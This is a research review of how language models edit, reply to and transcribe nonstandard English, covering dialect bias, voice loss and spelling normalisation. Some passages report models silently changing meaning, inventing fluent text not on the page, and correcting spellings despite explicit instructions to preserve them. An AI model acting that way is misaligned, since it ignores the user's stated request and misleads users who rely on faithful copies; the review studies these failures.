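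The models varied more in their use of words that soften a claim, such as "perhaps". Gemini halved them, GPT-4o left them about as common as before, and DeepSeek slightly increased them, so the models didn't consistently make the students sound more or less certain.

Liu and Zhu argue that the students' questions and pronouns were informed cultural choices, and that the models erased them. But they had told the models to "comprehensively polish" the essays to the standard of "elite American/British academic discourse". Many human editors given those instructions would also have removed "I hate them". Liu and Zhu acknowledge the problem and recommend repeating the experiment with a neutral request. Their results show how these models edit when asked for elite academic English, and a student who asks for it should expect them to remove most uses of "we".

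### How students revised the same drafts

The same objection applies, though less strongly, to the studies by van Nuenen and by Sourati and colleagues. "Improve", "rephrase" and "polish" all invite change, so a model that changes a lot is still following the instruction. It would be more telling if models changed far more than people do when revising the same text, or if they went beyond corrections when asked only for corrections.

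In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on every draft, and the students then revised their own work. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five instructions, which they describe as general revision, minimal edits, grammar edits, completion and expansion.

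The models' general revisions were far heavier than the students' own. Students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%, while the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the words in each draft with the words in its revision, on a scale where 0 means every word is equally frequent in both. The students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude, which distorted the essays least of the models, averaged 0.476.

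The study compared meaning by converting each essay into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that essays with similar content end up close together. The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly, in various directions. Revisions by all three models shifted them further, and in much the same direction.

Since the students and the models had the same comments, the comments alone can't explain the gap. Effort might explain part of it, because rewriting an essay takes a student an evening and a model a few seconds. A student's light revision may reflect how much work they were willing to do as well as what they wanted to keep. The students also knew what they had meant, while the models had to infer it from the draft.

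The other studies lack evidence about minimal edits, the smallest changes that remove an error, and the "minimal edits" condition in Abdulhai and colleagues' study adds very little. They describe it as making only necessary corrections, but the instruction given in an appendix was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That asks for a new version of similar length. The models reduced pronouns by 31 to 56% under this instruction, which van Nuenen cites as a sign that small requests lead to large changes. By one measure, the models also moved the essays' meaning by 0.225 to 0.312, compared with 0.199 to 0.383 when asked to expand them.

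### When the request is only to fix mistakes

For the grammar edits, Abdulhai and colleagues used a narrow prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar." Some of the results are alarming. One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude changed this reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses it, but left the conclusion as America not being ready. Claude also dropped the student's "perhaps".

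However, the models had received the expert's comments along with that instruction, and those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model that changed an argument may have been following them. When Abdulhai and colleagues ran the grammar edits without comments, meaning changed much less. Gemini's average shift fell from 0.033 to 0.012 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.042 to 0.013, while Claude's was 0.010 without comments. So most of the change in meaning seems to have come from combining a narrow request with broad advice. These figures don't measure whether the models also preserved the students' style.

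Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*. When people write in a second language, their first language leaves traces in their phrasing as well as in their mistakes. The study used 450 essays by learners of English, 50 for each of nine first languages, to test how well a model could identify each writer's first language after different amounts of editing.

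The study compared five versions of each essay: the original, one with minimal corrections by a human expert, one with minimal corrections by a specialised program, and two by GPT-4o-mini, an everyday chat model. GPT-4o-mini was asked to "Improve my English grammar and fix my errors" for one version, and to rewrite the text so that it sounded natural and fluent while preserving its meaning and tone for the other. GPT-4o then tried to identify each writer's first language, with names and places hidden so that it couldn't rely on them.

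| Version | Word changes separating it from the expert's version, per 100 words | First language identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 88.9% |
| Expert's minimal corrections | 0 | 85.1% |
| Program's minimal corrections | 9.7 | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to fix errors | 26.3 | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to rewrite | 54.2 | 28.7% |

When an expert corrected all the mistakes, the classifier's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, so most of what it relied on was still in the text. When GPT-4o-mini corrected them, accuracy fell by 24 points. A second classifier, Qwen3.6-Plus, was less accurate throughout, but its accuracy was also about 20 points lower on GPT-4o-mini's corrections than on the expert's.

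The middle column shows that the learners' uncorrected essays were about 13 word changes per 100 away from the expert's minimal correction, while GPT-4o-mini's corrected essays were about 26 away, twice as far. Some of that distance arises because there is usually more than one good way to fix a sentence. But the same is true for the specialised program, and its corrections were much closer to the expert's.

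A sentence by a Hindi speaker illustrates the extra changes. The expert corrected its ending to "most learners search for an online method", which is grammatical if slightly unusual. GPT-4o-mini wrote "most learners look for online methods". This is a fluency edit, a change that makes text read more smoothly whether or not it contained an error. Another sentence in the same collection contains the obscure phrase "known as across word", which the specialised program left unchanged. GPT-4o-mini guessed at the meaning and replaced the phrase with "referred to as a foreign language", when asking the learner would have been safer.

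This is the best evidence in these studies that a chat assistant goes beyond corrections when asked only for corrections. Specialists in grammar correction call this over-correction. "Improve my English grammar" might invite a little more than "fix my errors" alone, but it doesn't ask for new vocabulary. The main limitation is that one small and now fairly old model did all the chat-assistant editing, with one wording of the request. Newer models may make fewer unrequested changes, or may respond better to an instruction to change nothing else.

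### Voice and deliberate departures

These experiments mostly count features that occur in every variety of English, so they don't directly measure what happens to deliberate nonstandard language. Measuring that would require knowing which nonstandard forms the writers would choose to keep and checking whether those forms survived the edit.

If an assistant changed "We was broke" to "We were broke" in the passage about Mama and the shop sign, van Nuenen's 13 markers would barely change, because both verbs are function words and the average word length would rise by only a fraction of a letter. Changing "can't" to "cannot" would affect the markers much more, although both forms are standard. Van Nuenen does quote one clear loss of a nonstandard spelling. Gemini removed "gonna" when asked only to rewrite a transcript of a health insurance executive talking about their work. But the study doesn't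 count such losses, and van Nuenen recommends further work on writing in which speech, dialect or nonstandard language is central.

Sourati and colleagues measure variety and clues to identity, and Liu and Zhu count ways of addressing the reader. A nonstandard spelling or verb form could affect some of these scores, but readers couldn't tell from the scores whether the assistant had kept, changed or removed it. Uluslu and colleagues come closest to tracking this, because they separate the errors that an expert corrected from the unusual phrasing that the expert left in. But the expert judged the learners' grammar, not what they wanted to keep. Some learners would gladly lose every trace of their first language, while others would want to keep a phrase they had deliberately translated from it.

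Only Abdulhai and colleagues asked writers what they thought of the result, in a separate study in which people wrote essays from scratch. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of those 55 used it lightly, for advice or information, or not at all for the text. Their essays, and their opinions of them, resembled those of the people who wrote without AI.

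The heavy users, who had the model generate much of the text, rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. GPT-4o also classified their essays as neutral, meaning they avoided taking a side, more often. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote alone. People chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have cared less about the essay or held weaker opinions to begin with.

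The heavy users were nevertheless about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote without AI. Some may not have minded losing their voice in a short essay for a paid study, but might mind it in a memoir. A user who is satisfied with an assistant's edits may therefore still have noticed that the text no longer sounds like them.

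## Do language models treat African American English as something to correct?

Language models favour Standard American English even when continuing a text in African American English (AAE), and chat assistants almost never use AAE in reply to people who do. They would probably also standardise AAE when editing, but the experiments on AAE mostly tested other tasks. The closest editing experiment covered Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. When asked to make texts more professional and grammatical, the models removed about half of the regional expressions.

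*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026), published in July and revised in October, reports the most detailed tests of AAE. The tests used six open-weight models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters.

### Matched versions of real tweets

To test whether a model treats AAE differently, researchers need texts that differ in dialect but not in meaning. Several earlier collections started with SAE and used rules or a language model to turn it into AAE, which risks producing sentences that no speaker would say. Wu and colleagues started with real tweets from TwitterAAE, which uses demographic estimates to identify likely AAE speakers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE, and the researchers then translated the result back into AAE.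 This produced triplets made up of the original tweet, an SAE version and a second AAE version. Of 17,495 attempts, 16 failed, mostly because the translator's safety filter blocked the tweet, leaving 17,479 triplets.

Three native AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 examples without seeing any model's results. Their semantic agreement score was 83.0%, so perhaps one translation in six lost or changed part of the meaning. An automatic comparison scored higher, at 0.95 out of 1. But it compared the original tweets with the back-translations, so it is only indirect evidence about the intermediate SAE versions.

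### Does the dialect change the label?

In one test, each model labelled the sentiment of every version as positive, neutral or negative. If two versions mean the same thing, they should get the same label. Three of the same researchers had already proposed a score for this in 2025. Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari, in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, called it Dialect Group Invariance (DGI):

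DGI = (pairs where f(AAE) = f(SAE)) ÷ (all pairs)

Here f is the model's label. A score of 1 means that the dialect never changed the label. On 5,000 tweets, four models scored between 0.72 and 0.79. In one tweet, the writer thanked God for waking her up and asked for strength "cuz these ppl irking my nerves". Claude 3 Haiku labelled the tweet negative but its Standard American English version positive.

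A low DGI may be the translator's fault, if the translation changed the tone. Wu and colleagues therefore introduced conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), which counts only the tweets whose two AAE versions got the same label:

cDGI = P( f(AAE) = f(SAE) | f(AAE) = f(AAE_back) )

AAE_back is the back-translation, and the vertical bar means "given that". If a tweet's label stayed the same after translation into SAE and back, translation probably didn't distort the tweet, so a different label for the SAE version is more likely to come from the dialect. They also left out tweets that at least two of the three speakers didn't find natural.

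The scores ranged from 0.866 for Google's Gemma-3 to 0.525 for Meta's Llama 3.1, so between 13% and 48% of these tweets got a different label in SAE.

The worst scores are partly due to erratic labelling. The study's figures imply that Llama gave the two AAE versions of a tweet the same label only about 50% of the time, barely more than the 47% for an AAE version and its SAE translation. DeepSeek-R1 was similar. cDGI can't fully correct for this, because a model that labelled at random would sometimes give both AAE versions the same label by chance, and would then usually give the SAE version a different one. The evidence is much clearer for the other four models, which gave the two AAE versions the same label roughly 91 to 97% of the time, but gave the AAE and SAE versions the same label only 78 to 85% of the time.

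### Which continuation does a model expect?

A model could label both versions correctly and still favour SAE when it writes. To test this, Wu and colleagues split each tweet and its translation into a beginning and an ending. In their example, after "I was finna call you later", the model can continue with the AAE "but I hadda finish my homework first" or the SAE "but I had to finish my homework first".

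The test measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. All six models gave the SAE ending lower perplexity than the AAE ending after an SAE beginning, as they should, but also after an AAE beginning.

The log-probability (LP) score combines both situations in one number. It compares how strongly the model favours the matching ending in each dialect:

LP = [log P(SAE ending | SAE beginning) − log P(AAE ending | SAE beginning)] − [log P(AAE ending | AAE beginning) − log P(SAE ending | AAE beginning)]

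If a model followed both dialects equally well, the brackets would be equal and LP would be zero. LP was positive for all six models, which means each was more inclined to stay in SAE than in AAE.

The score was also positive for all four groups of AAE features the researchers examined. The group containing negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", had the highest score in every model. Markers such as habitual "be" had smaller effects. This suggests that, in the passage about Mama and the shop sign, "don't nobody wait up" is at greater risk than "He be working late".

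In a simpler test, each model was given both endings and asked which one "best follows the context". The table shows how often each model picked the AAE ending after an AAE beginning, alongside the other scores.

| Model | cDGI (1 = same label in both dialects) | LP (0 = no preference for SAE) | AAE ending chosen after AAE beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.866 | 89.3 | 63.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.827 | 60.6 | 40.1% |
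| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.815 | 57.3 | 43.4% |
| Phi-3 | 0.792 | 70.8 | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.583 | 68.9 | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.525 | 34.9 | 44.6% |

Four models usually picked SAE, but Gemma-3 picked AAE 63.4% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to 50% whether the text began in AAE or SAE, so the dialect seems to have had little effect on its choices.

These percentages are sensitive to the choice of tweets and to where the researchers cut each sentence. On a separate set of tweets from the same collection, Gemma-3 picked the AAE ending only 42.9% of the time. When the researchers cut at the midpoint instead of at a shift in meaning, Phi-4's figure rose from 40.1% to 60.1%. They attribute this to midpoint cuts that leave missing or repeated words where a beginning from one version meets an ending from the other. A model may then reject the ending for reasons unrelated to dialect.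 The effects of these mismatches fall on both sides of the LP score and largely cancel, and LP hardly changed with the cut. LP is therefore the more trustworthy measure, although it ranks Gemma-3 as the model that favours SAE most.

Wherever the tweets are cut, the SAE endings are tidier as well as more standard, because Gemini wrote them, while Twitter users typed the AAE ones. In one example, Mistral preferred "when I'm on hold for less than one minute, it will hang up" to an original that ended "it Would Hang Upp". That original ending has nonstandard capitals and spelling but no distinctively AAE grammar. Some of the preference for SAE may therefore be a preference for clean spelling or for machine-written prose. The results for negative concord suggest that grammar matters too, but tweets that contain it may also be more informal in other ways.

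### Steering a model towards AAE

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce the preference with activation steering, which changes how a model behaves without retraining it. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word as a long list of numbers called activations. Steering adds other numbers to these activations while the model runs.

To find what to add, the researchers ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE beginnings through each model, took the difference between the two sets of activations at the last word, and averaged it across the pairs. This gave a direction for each layer that points from SAE towards AAE.

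They then used causal tracing to choose which layers to steer. For 1,200 sentences with AAE features, they scrambled the model's representation of words such as "ain't" with random noise. They restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the model's normal behaviour returned. They chose the four layers with the largest effect.

When the model writes, the program changes the activations in those four layers:

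new activation = old activation + β × w × d

Here d is the layer's direction, w is larger for layers that had more effect in the tracing, and β sets the overall strength. Setting β too high hurts performance. At the highest setting, Phi-4 picked the SAE ending after an SAE beginning only 68% of the time, down from 89%. The researchers therefore chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 others.

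The next table shows how often models chose an AAE ending after an AAE beginning in that final test. LoRA is a low-compute form of retraining that adjusts a small number of added parameters. "Examples" means the prompt included four solved examples in which the matching dialect was the right answer.

| Model | Unchanged | Examples | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
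| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the share by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for LoRA. When the beginning was in Standard American English (SAE), the steered models still picked the SAE ending almost as often as before, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed.

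In this table, steering's gains are roughly three times those from solved examples, so Wu and colleagues exaggerate its advantage when they summarise it as 5 to 20 times as effective as prompting. They also tried a written instruction, which helped less, but it told the models to ignore "dialect-specific wording" and judge only by meaning. A plain request to match the writer's dialect might have worked better.

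The same three AAE speakers then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 tweets, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered version in 9.8%, with ties in the rest. They also found the steered version more natural in 63.3% of cases and the unsteered version in 10.6%. They flagged exaggerated AAE in 35.2% of the unsteered continuations but only 5.1% of the steered ones. Without steering, the models apparently attempted AAE in some cases and overdid it. The raters belonged to the research team and may have guessed that the text with more convincing AAE was the steered one, so the comparison needs to be repeated with outside speakers.

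Much of the bias remained after steering. The steered models still chose SAE endings after AAE beginnings between a third and a half of the time, and LP fell by only 7 to 21%. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so a developer could use it but a ChatGPT user could not.

The models in this study chose between endings or wrote new ones, but they didn't correct anyone's text, despite the study's title. A model that predicts SAE after "Ain't nobody" may be more likely to change those words when it edits, but an editing model is also given the words and an instruction about what to do with them. Only an editing test could show whether it would change them, and whether steering would make it leave AAE alone or add AAE to sentences the writer had written in SAE.

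### How models reply to dialect

Tweets are also an unusual kind of AAE, with their own spellings and abbreviations. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, instead used 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews in which an African American interviewer talked to someone they knew well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini then wrote the next turn for one of the speakers, using a one-line summary of what that person actually said next.

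A separate program checked the results for five AAE features, including habitual "be" and the missing copula. It found at least one in 5.0 to 7.5% of the models' turns, depending on the model and its settings, and in 14% of the real turns. The 14% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 100 turns. But this task is close to ghostwriting, and the models made the speakers sound more standard than they were.

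An inability to recognise AAE doesn't explain this. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked about one feature at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode scored up to 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. With one prompt, it identified all 12 excerpts containing habitual "be" with no false alarms. Yet in the same mode it used the least AAE in its own turns. An assistant may therefore be able to explain "He be working late" correctly and still write "He is working late".

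In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 ordinary requests for help, such as asking for tips on buying theatre tickets, in SAE and in several other varieties. They then measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety, ignoring phrases copied from the request. On their scale, 0 means the user's variety made no difference to the reply, and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did.

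Five commercial chatbots scored at most 0.009 for AAE, but 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin, so they don't avoid every nonstandard variety. Inability is again a poor explanation, because OLMo-2-7B, an open model, used AAE features at 57% of the rate found in real AAE when asked to reply in the user's variety, compared with about 1% by default. However, Kou and colleagues used rules to produce the dialect requests, and models might reply differently to real users' writing.

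These results continue a pattern that Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, found in GPT-3.5. They gave it about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted ten typical features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The AAE messages contained 63 such features and the replies only 2, or 3%. The figure was also 3% for Singaporean English, 13% for Nigerian English and 16% for Indian English, compared with 78% for SAE. The count favored SAE because the model uses its features anyway. British spelling is a fairer comparison because it is also standard. It appeared in 45% of the British messages and only about 5% of the replies.

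Fleisig and colleagues also asked the models to imitate the writer's style. Native speakers rated GPT-3.5's imitations as more stereotyping than its normal replies. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but speakers rated them as 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean called an exaggerated reply "slightly cringeworthy". A reply in SAE does not change the user's own words, though whether people want chatbots to reply in another variety is a separate question.

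### When models edit dialect

None of these studies asked an assistant simply to proofread a text in AAE and then counted how many dialect features remained. Deas and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models to translate between AAE and mainstream American English. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they had AAE speakers write the mainstream versions. The models had more trouble interpreting and producing AAE than mainstream English. In one case, a speaker's mainstream version ended "that's the only thing working", but ChatGPT's AAE version ended "that's the only thing keepin' me going", which means something different. Because translation requires changing the dialect, this experiment tested comprehension and couldn't show what models change without being asked.

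Editing can also blur the difference between two standard varieties of English. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote research abstracts, and another model then classified them by the writer's language background. In one group, that model correctly identified only 11.3% of the British abstracts after rewriting, and it labelled more abstracts overall as American than it had before.

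The most direct evidence comes from *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026). The researchers collected emails, news articles and social media posts with expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, and had five small open models edit them. In one Indian example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly".

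When asked to make a text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed 53.1% of these expressions. They removed 71.5% of expressions of politeness or social position, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", 56.3% of grammatical constructions such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of regional vocabulary. The polite expressions are the most surprising losses, because "kindly" is grammatical in every variety of English. But asking for "professional" text invites changes of tone, and the study included no speakers of these varieties to say which changes they would have accepted.

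Navneet and colleagues also report a much lower figure for the same request, an average loss of 11.6% per text. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the average includes texts with no regional expressions to lose. It probably does, since the 1,490 texts contain only 624 such expressions.

They then asked the models to improve clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions". The average loss fell by 29%, close to the 32% reduction in stylistic change that van Nuenen got by asking models to keep the author's voice. But much of the 29% drop came from leaving the word "professional" out of the request. Asking only for better clarity and grammar reduced the loss by 19%, and adding the instruction to preserve regional expressions reduced the remaining loss by only about 12%.

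## Can models keep quotations, irony and literary style as written?

Language models usually copy nonstandard text accurately, but they sometimes correct it without mentioning the change, even when told not to. Most of the evidence comes from transcription, where a model reads a picture of a page and types out the words. There is very little evidence on whether assistants keep irony or literary style when they edit.

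### Errors in quotations

A quotation records someone else's words, so editors have conventions for handling errors in it. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many American book publishers follow, allows writers to put "sic" (Latin for "thus") in square brackets after an error to show that it was in the original. It recommends this mainly where readers might otherwise blame the person quoting, and advises against using it just to point out unusual spelling. In the passage about Mama and the shop sign, "NO REFUNS [sic]" would be unnecessary because the next sentence already makes fun of the spelling. "He be working late [sic]" would be worse, because it would label a grammatical sentence of African American English as a mistake.

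The manual also lets writers make a few changes to a quotation without marking them. They can capitalise or lowercase its first letter, adjust the punctuation at the end, and correct an obvious typing error in a modern published source. With older works and manuscripts, they should generally keep the original spelling, and must tell readers if they modernise it.

An assistant often can't apply these rules by itself because it has the quotation but not the source. It can't determine whether a misspelling was in the original or the user introduced it while copying. The user can check the source, but only if the assistant leaves the misspelling in place or asks about it.

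### Two ways to transcribe an old document

Historians and archivists face the same choice on a larger scale when they transcribe documents. A diplomatic transcription keeps the original spelling, capitals, punctuation and abbreviations, while a normalized transcription modernizes them to make the text easier to read and search.

*Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (Domingo and Casacuberta, 2025) shows the original and modernized spellings of a line from *Don Quixote* in which the knight's horse complains of hunger. Cervantes's "No me dexa mi amo ni vn bocado" becomes "No me deja mi amo ni un bocado". The meaning is the same, but someone studying seventeenth-century spelling could use only the original.

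Normalization can also introduce errors. In one of Cervantes's plays, a character says "Salid fuera", ordering people to come out. "Salid" is still correct in modern Spanish, but three of the four programs that Domingo and Casacuberta tested changed it to "Salí", meaning "I went out". The fourth produced "Sali", a misspelling.

Medieval manuscripts require more guesswork, because scribes abbreviated so many words. In a Latin example from *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026), the scribe wrote "usib;" for "usibus". Clérice and colleagues recommend using one program to transcribe the page with its abbreviations and a second to normalize that transcription. Readers who find a strange word can then compare the two versions to see which step caused it.

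When a single model transcribes and normalizes text in one step, readers have no intermediate version to check, and such models have invented text. Clérice and colleagues cite research on birth certificates in which models that had learned to transcribe and normalize middle names could add one for a person who had none.

### What models change in old documents

Models also modernise spelling when their task is a diplomatic transcription. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) used eighteenth-century English books to compare TrOCR, a specialised text-recognition model, with Qwen2.5-VL, a general language model that can also read images. The researchers trained both on about 195,000 lines with the original spelling and tested them on about 10,000 others.

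Qwen was more accurate overall, with 0.60% of characters wrong compared with 1.05% for TrOCR. But some of its errors modernised the spelling, changing "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ". TrOCR's normalisation was mostly limited to joined letters, such as "æ", which it sometimes split into "ae".

Modernised spellings are hard to catch. A proofreader will notice "5everal", but "Ancient" looks right even where the original has "Antient". The change also barely affects the accuracy score, because it alters only one character. The same is true of some more serious errors. In one line, "rigorously enforced" became "merely enforced", which could mislead a historian about how strictly people applied a law. Vesalainen and colleagues don't report how often Qwen modernised words. The two models normalised text at similar overall rates, so they differ mainly in the kind of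 change they make.

*Unlocking the Archives* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which language models corrected rough transcriptions of handwritten historical documents. Nearly four-fifths of the errors left in the transcriptions involved punctuation, capitals or historical spellings that the models had corrected.

Models sometimes correct spelling even when told to keep it. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They told every system that accepted free-form instructions to preserve spelling, capitals and punctuation. Some models still made corrections, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

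The same model had the lowest median error rate, with 1.72% of characters wrong per page. Its mean was 11.17%, because it failed badly on some pages. Gardella and colleagues also found models skipping text, adding text that wasn't on the page and substituting words that changed the meaning.

Models can invent text that is entirely fluent. *CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical text recognition, gives the example of a German letter about planning railway branch lines, which a model without special training appears to have transcribed as a remark about the good weather.

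### How often models undo a misspelling

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, provide the best counts of how often models restore standard spelling. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean web text, then turned the pages into clear images. In one version, they scrambled letters inside some words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". They then asked 15 systems to extract the text, without mentioning the altered words.

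GPT-5.4-mini got 3.37% of the scrambled English words wrong, and in 24% of those errors it had restored the original word. It therefore restored about 0.8% of all the scrambled words. The highest rate by this calculation was about 4.8%, for InternVL3.5-4B, a small open model, while Gemini 3 Flash restored none. Lee and colleagues sometimes describe figures like the 24% as shares of all the scrambled words, which makes the problem sound much worse than it is.

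The altered words also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, got 0.40% of words wrong on the original pages and 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on the scrambled pages. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate on the unaltered words hardly changed.

In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read a single highlighted word. It restored the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with some letters replaced by similar-looking ones, but never for words made of random letters. Among the scrambled words, it restored 8 to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Models may therefore be most likely to correct short misspellings that still resemble a real word, such as "REFUNS".

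Lee and colleagues also told two small models to transcribe everything exactly and not to correct any words. These instructions removed roughly 30 to 50% of the extra errors that the altered text caused, but both models made slightly more errors on ordinary pages.

These rates don't show how often a chat assistant would correct a quotation while editing. An editing assistant receives text, so it doesn't have to read the words from an image. But proofreading, unlike transcription, involves looking for mistakes.

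### Pupils' mistakes

Whether an assistant should correct a mistake can depend on who is asking and why. A pupil who writes "recieve" would probably want it fixed, but a teacher who photographs the pupil's work to mark it needs the misspelling preserved.

Researchers have had to write special rules for such records. Gold, Laarmann-Quante and Zesch (2023), in *Preserving the Authenticity of Handwritten Learner Language*, wrote guidelines for human transcribers because existing transcripts of young learners' handwriting typically normalized or ignored misspellings and crossings-out. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), which tests how well models transcribe university students' answers, tells the models that if a student wrote "F = m", they must not complete the formula as "F = ma".

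*OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) presents 77,572 images of handwriting, many from the mathematics answer sheets of more than 6,000 students. For the images the researchers collected themselves, experts checked the transcriptions and kept the students' misspellings and miscopied numbers. Several of the 13 systems they tested produced plausible corrections that didn't match the handwriting. Guo and colleagues give examples from two large open models but don't report how often this happened. A rate from these images would also be hard to generalise, because they selected public images that one of those models had read badly.

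Speech recognition has the same problem. In *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language* (2024), OpenAI's Whisper model changed a learner's "for fly" to "to fly", while the researchers' own model, trained to preserve errors, kept "for fly". The paper's four examples are hand-picked, so they show that such training can work, but not how reliably.

### Can models make mistakes on request?

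A model might also struggle with nonstandard text because training has made it less likely to produce it. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that require models to break habits learned in training. Some call for code without comments or deliberately wrong answers.

The "Intentional Textual Flaws" category has 86 questions. In one, the model must explain in three sentences why people stop at red lights, with one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. Other language models graded the answers, and their grading was 98% accurate when checked against scores verified by human experts. The table shows some of the scores for this category.

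| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 88.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 83.7% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 47.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 14.0% | 8.5% |

The best models could usually make the requested mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did much better, as the two versions of Qwen3-30B show. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to training data cleaned so carefully that it rarely contains deliberate errors. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on different data. Some models may also have failed because they miscounted the typos.

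Each language has only 43 questions, so each question is worth more than two percentage points. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and there don't seem to be published scores for current models.

The test is also only indirectly relevant to editing. To keep "profeshunal", a model has to copy an existing misspelling, which should be easier than inventing one. But a model can pass the test because the question asks for mistakes, whereas a user who types "proofread this" hasn't said that one of the misspellings is a joke.

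### What "typo neurons" do

The internal workings of models might partly explain unwanted corrections. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons that help a model understand misspelt words. A neuron is one of the many small units in a model's layers, each of which produces a number that depends on the text.

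The researchers gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They then inserted random characters into the important words, as in "a youneg s5wan". Typos also change how a model divides a word into pieces, so they prepared a third version with correct spelling but as many pieces as the misspelt one. They scored each neuron as follows:

Δ = s(typo) − max( s(clean), s(split) )

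Here s is the neuron's average activity on each version, and "split" is the third version. A high score means the neuron is more active when there is a typo, and the extra pieces alone don't explain the increase. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

When the definition contained one typo, switching off these typo neurons cut the smallest Gemma 2 model's accuracy from 86% to 73%. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. But switching off the typo neurons also cut accuracy on correctly spelt definitions, from 100% to 84%. The neurons therefore seem to help the model process language more generally, as well as fix typos.

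This internal repair helps a model interpret misspelt words, but nobody has shown that it causes silent corrections. The models in this study guessed words from definitions and never had to copy or edit the misspelt text. An assistant needs to connect "profeshunal" with "professional" to interpret the joke, but it can still leave the spelling alone.

Lee and colleagues' study of transcription comes closer to showing a connection. Qwen3-VL-4B restored scrambled words almost only when its internal representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. It also directed more attention to the altered words than to normal ones, so it hadn't overlooked them. But this is a correlation in one small model. Researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the corrections stopped to establish a cause.

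### Irony and expressive spelling

Linguists use the term "eye dialect" for spellings such as "sez" and "wuz", which look nonstandard but stand for the ordinary pronunciation. "Profeshunal" works the same way. It sounds just like "professional", so the misspelling can add only a comment that the shop isn't professional.

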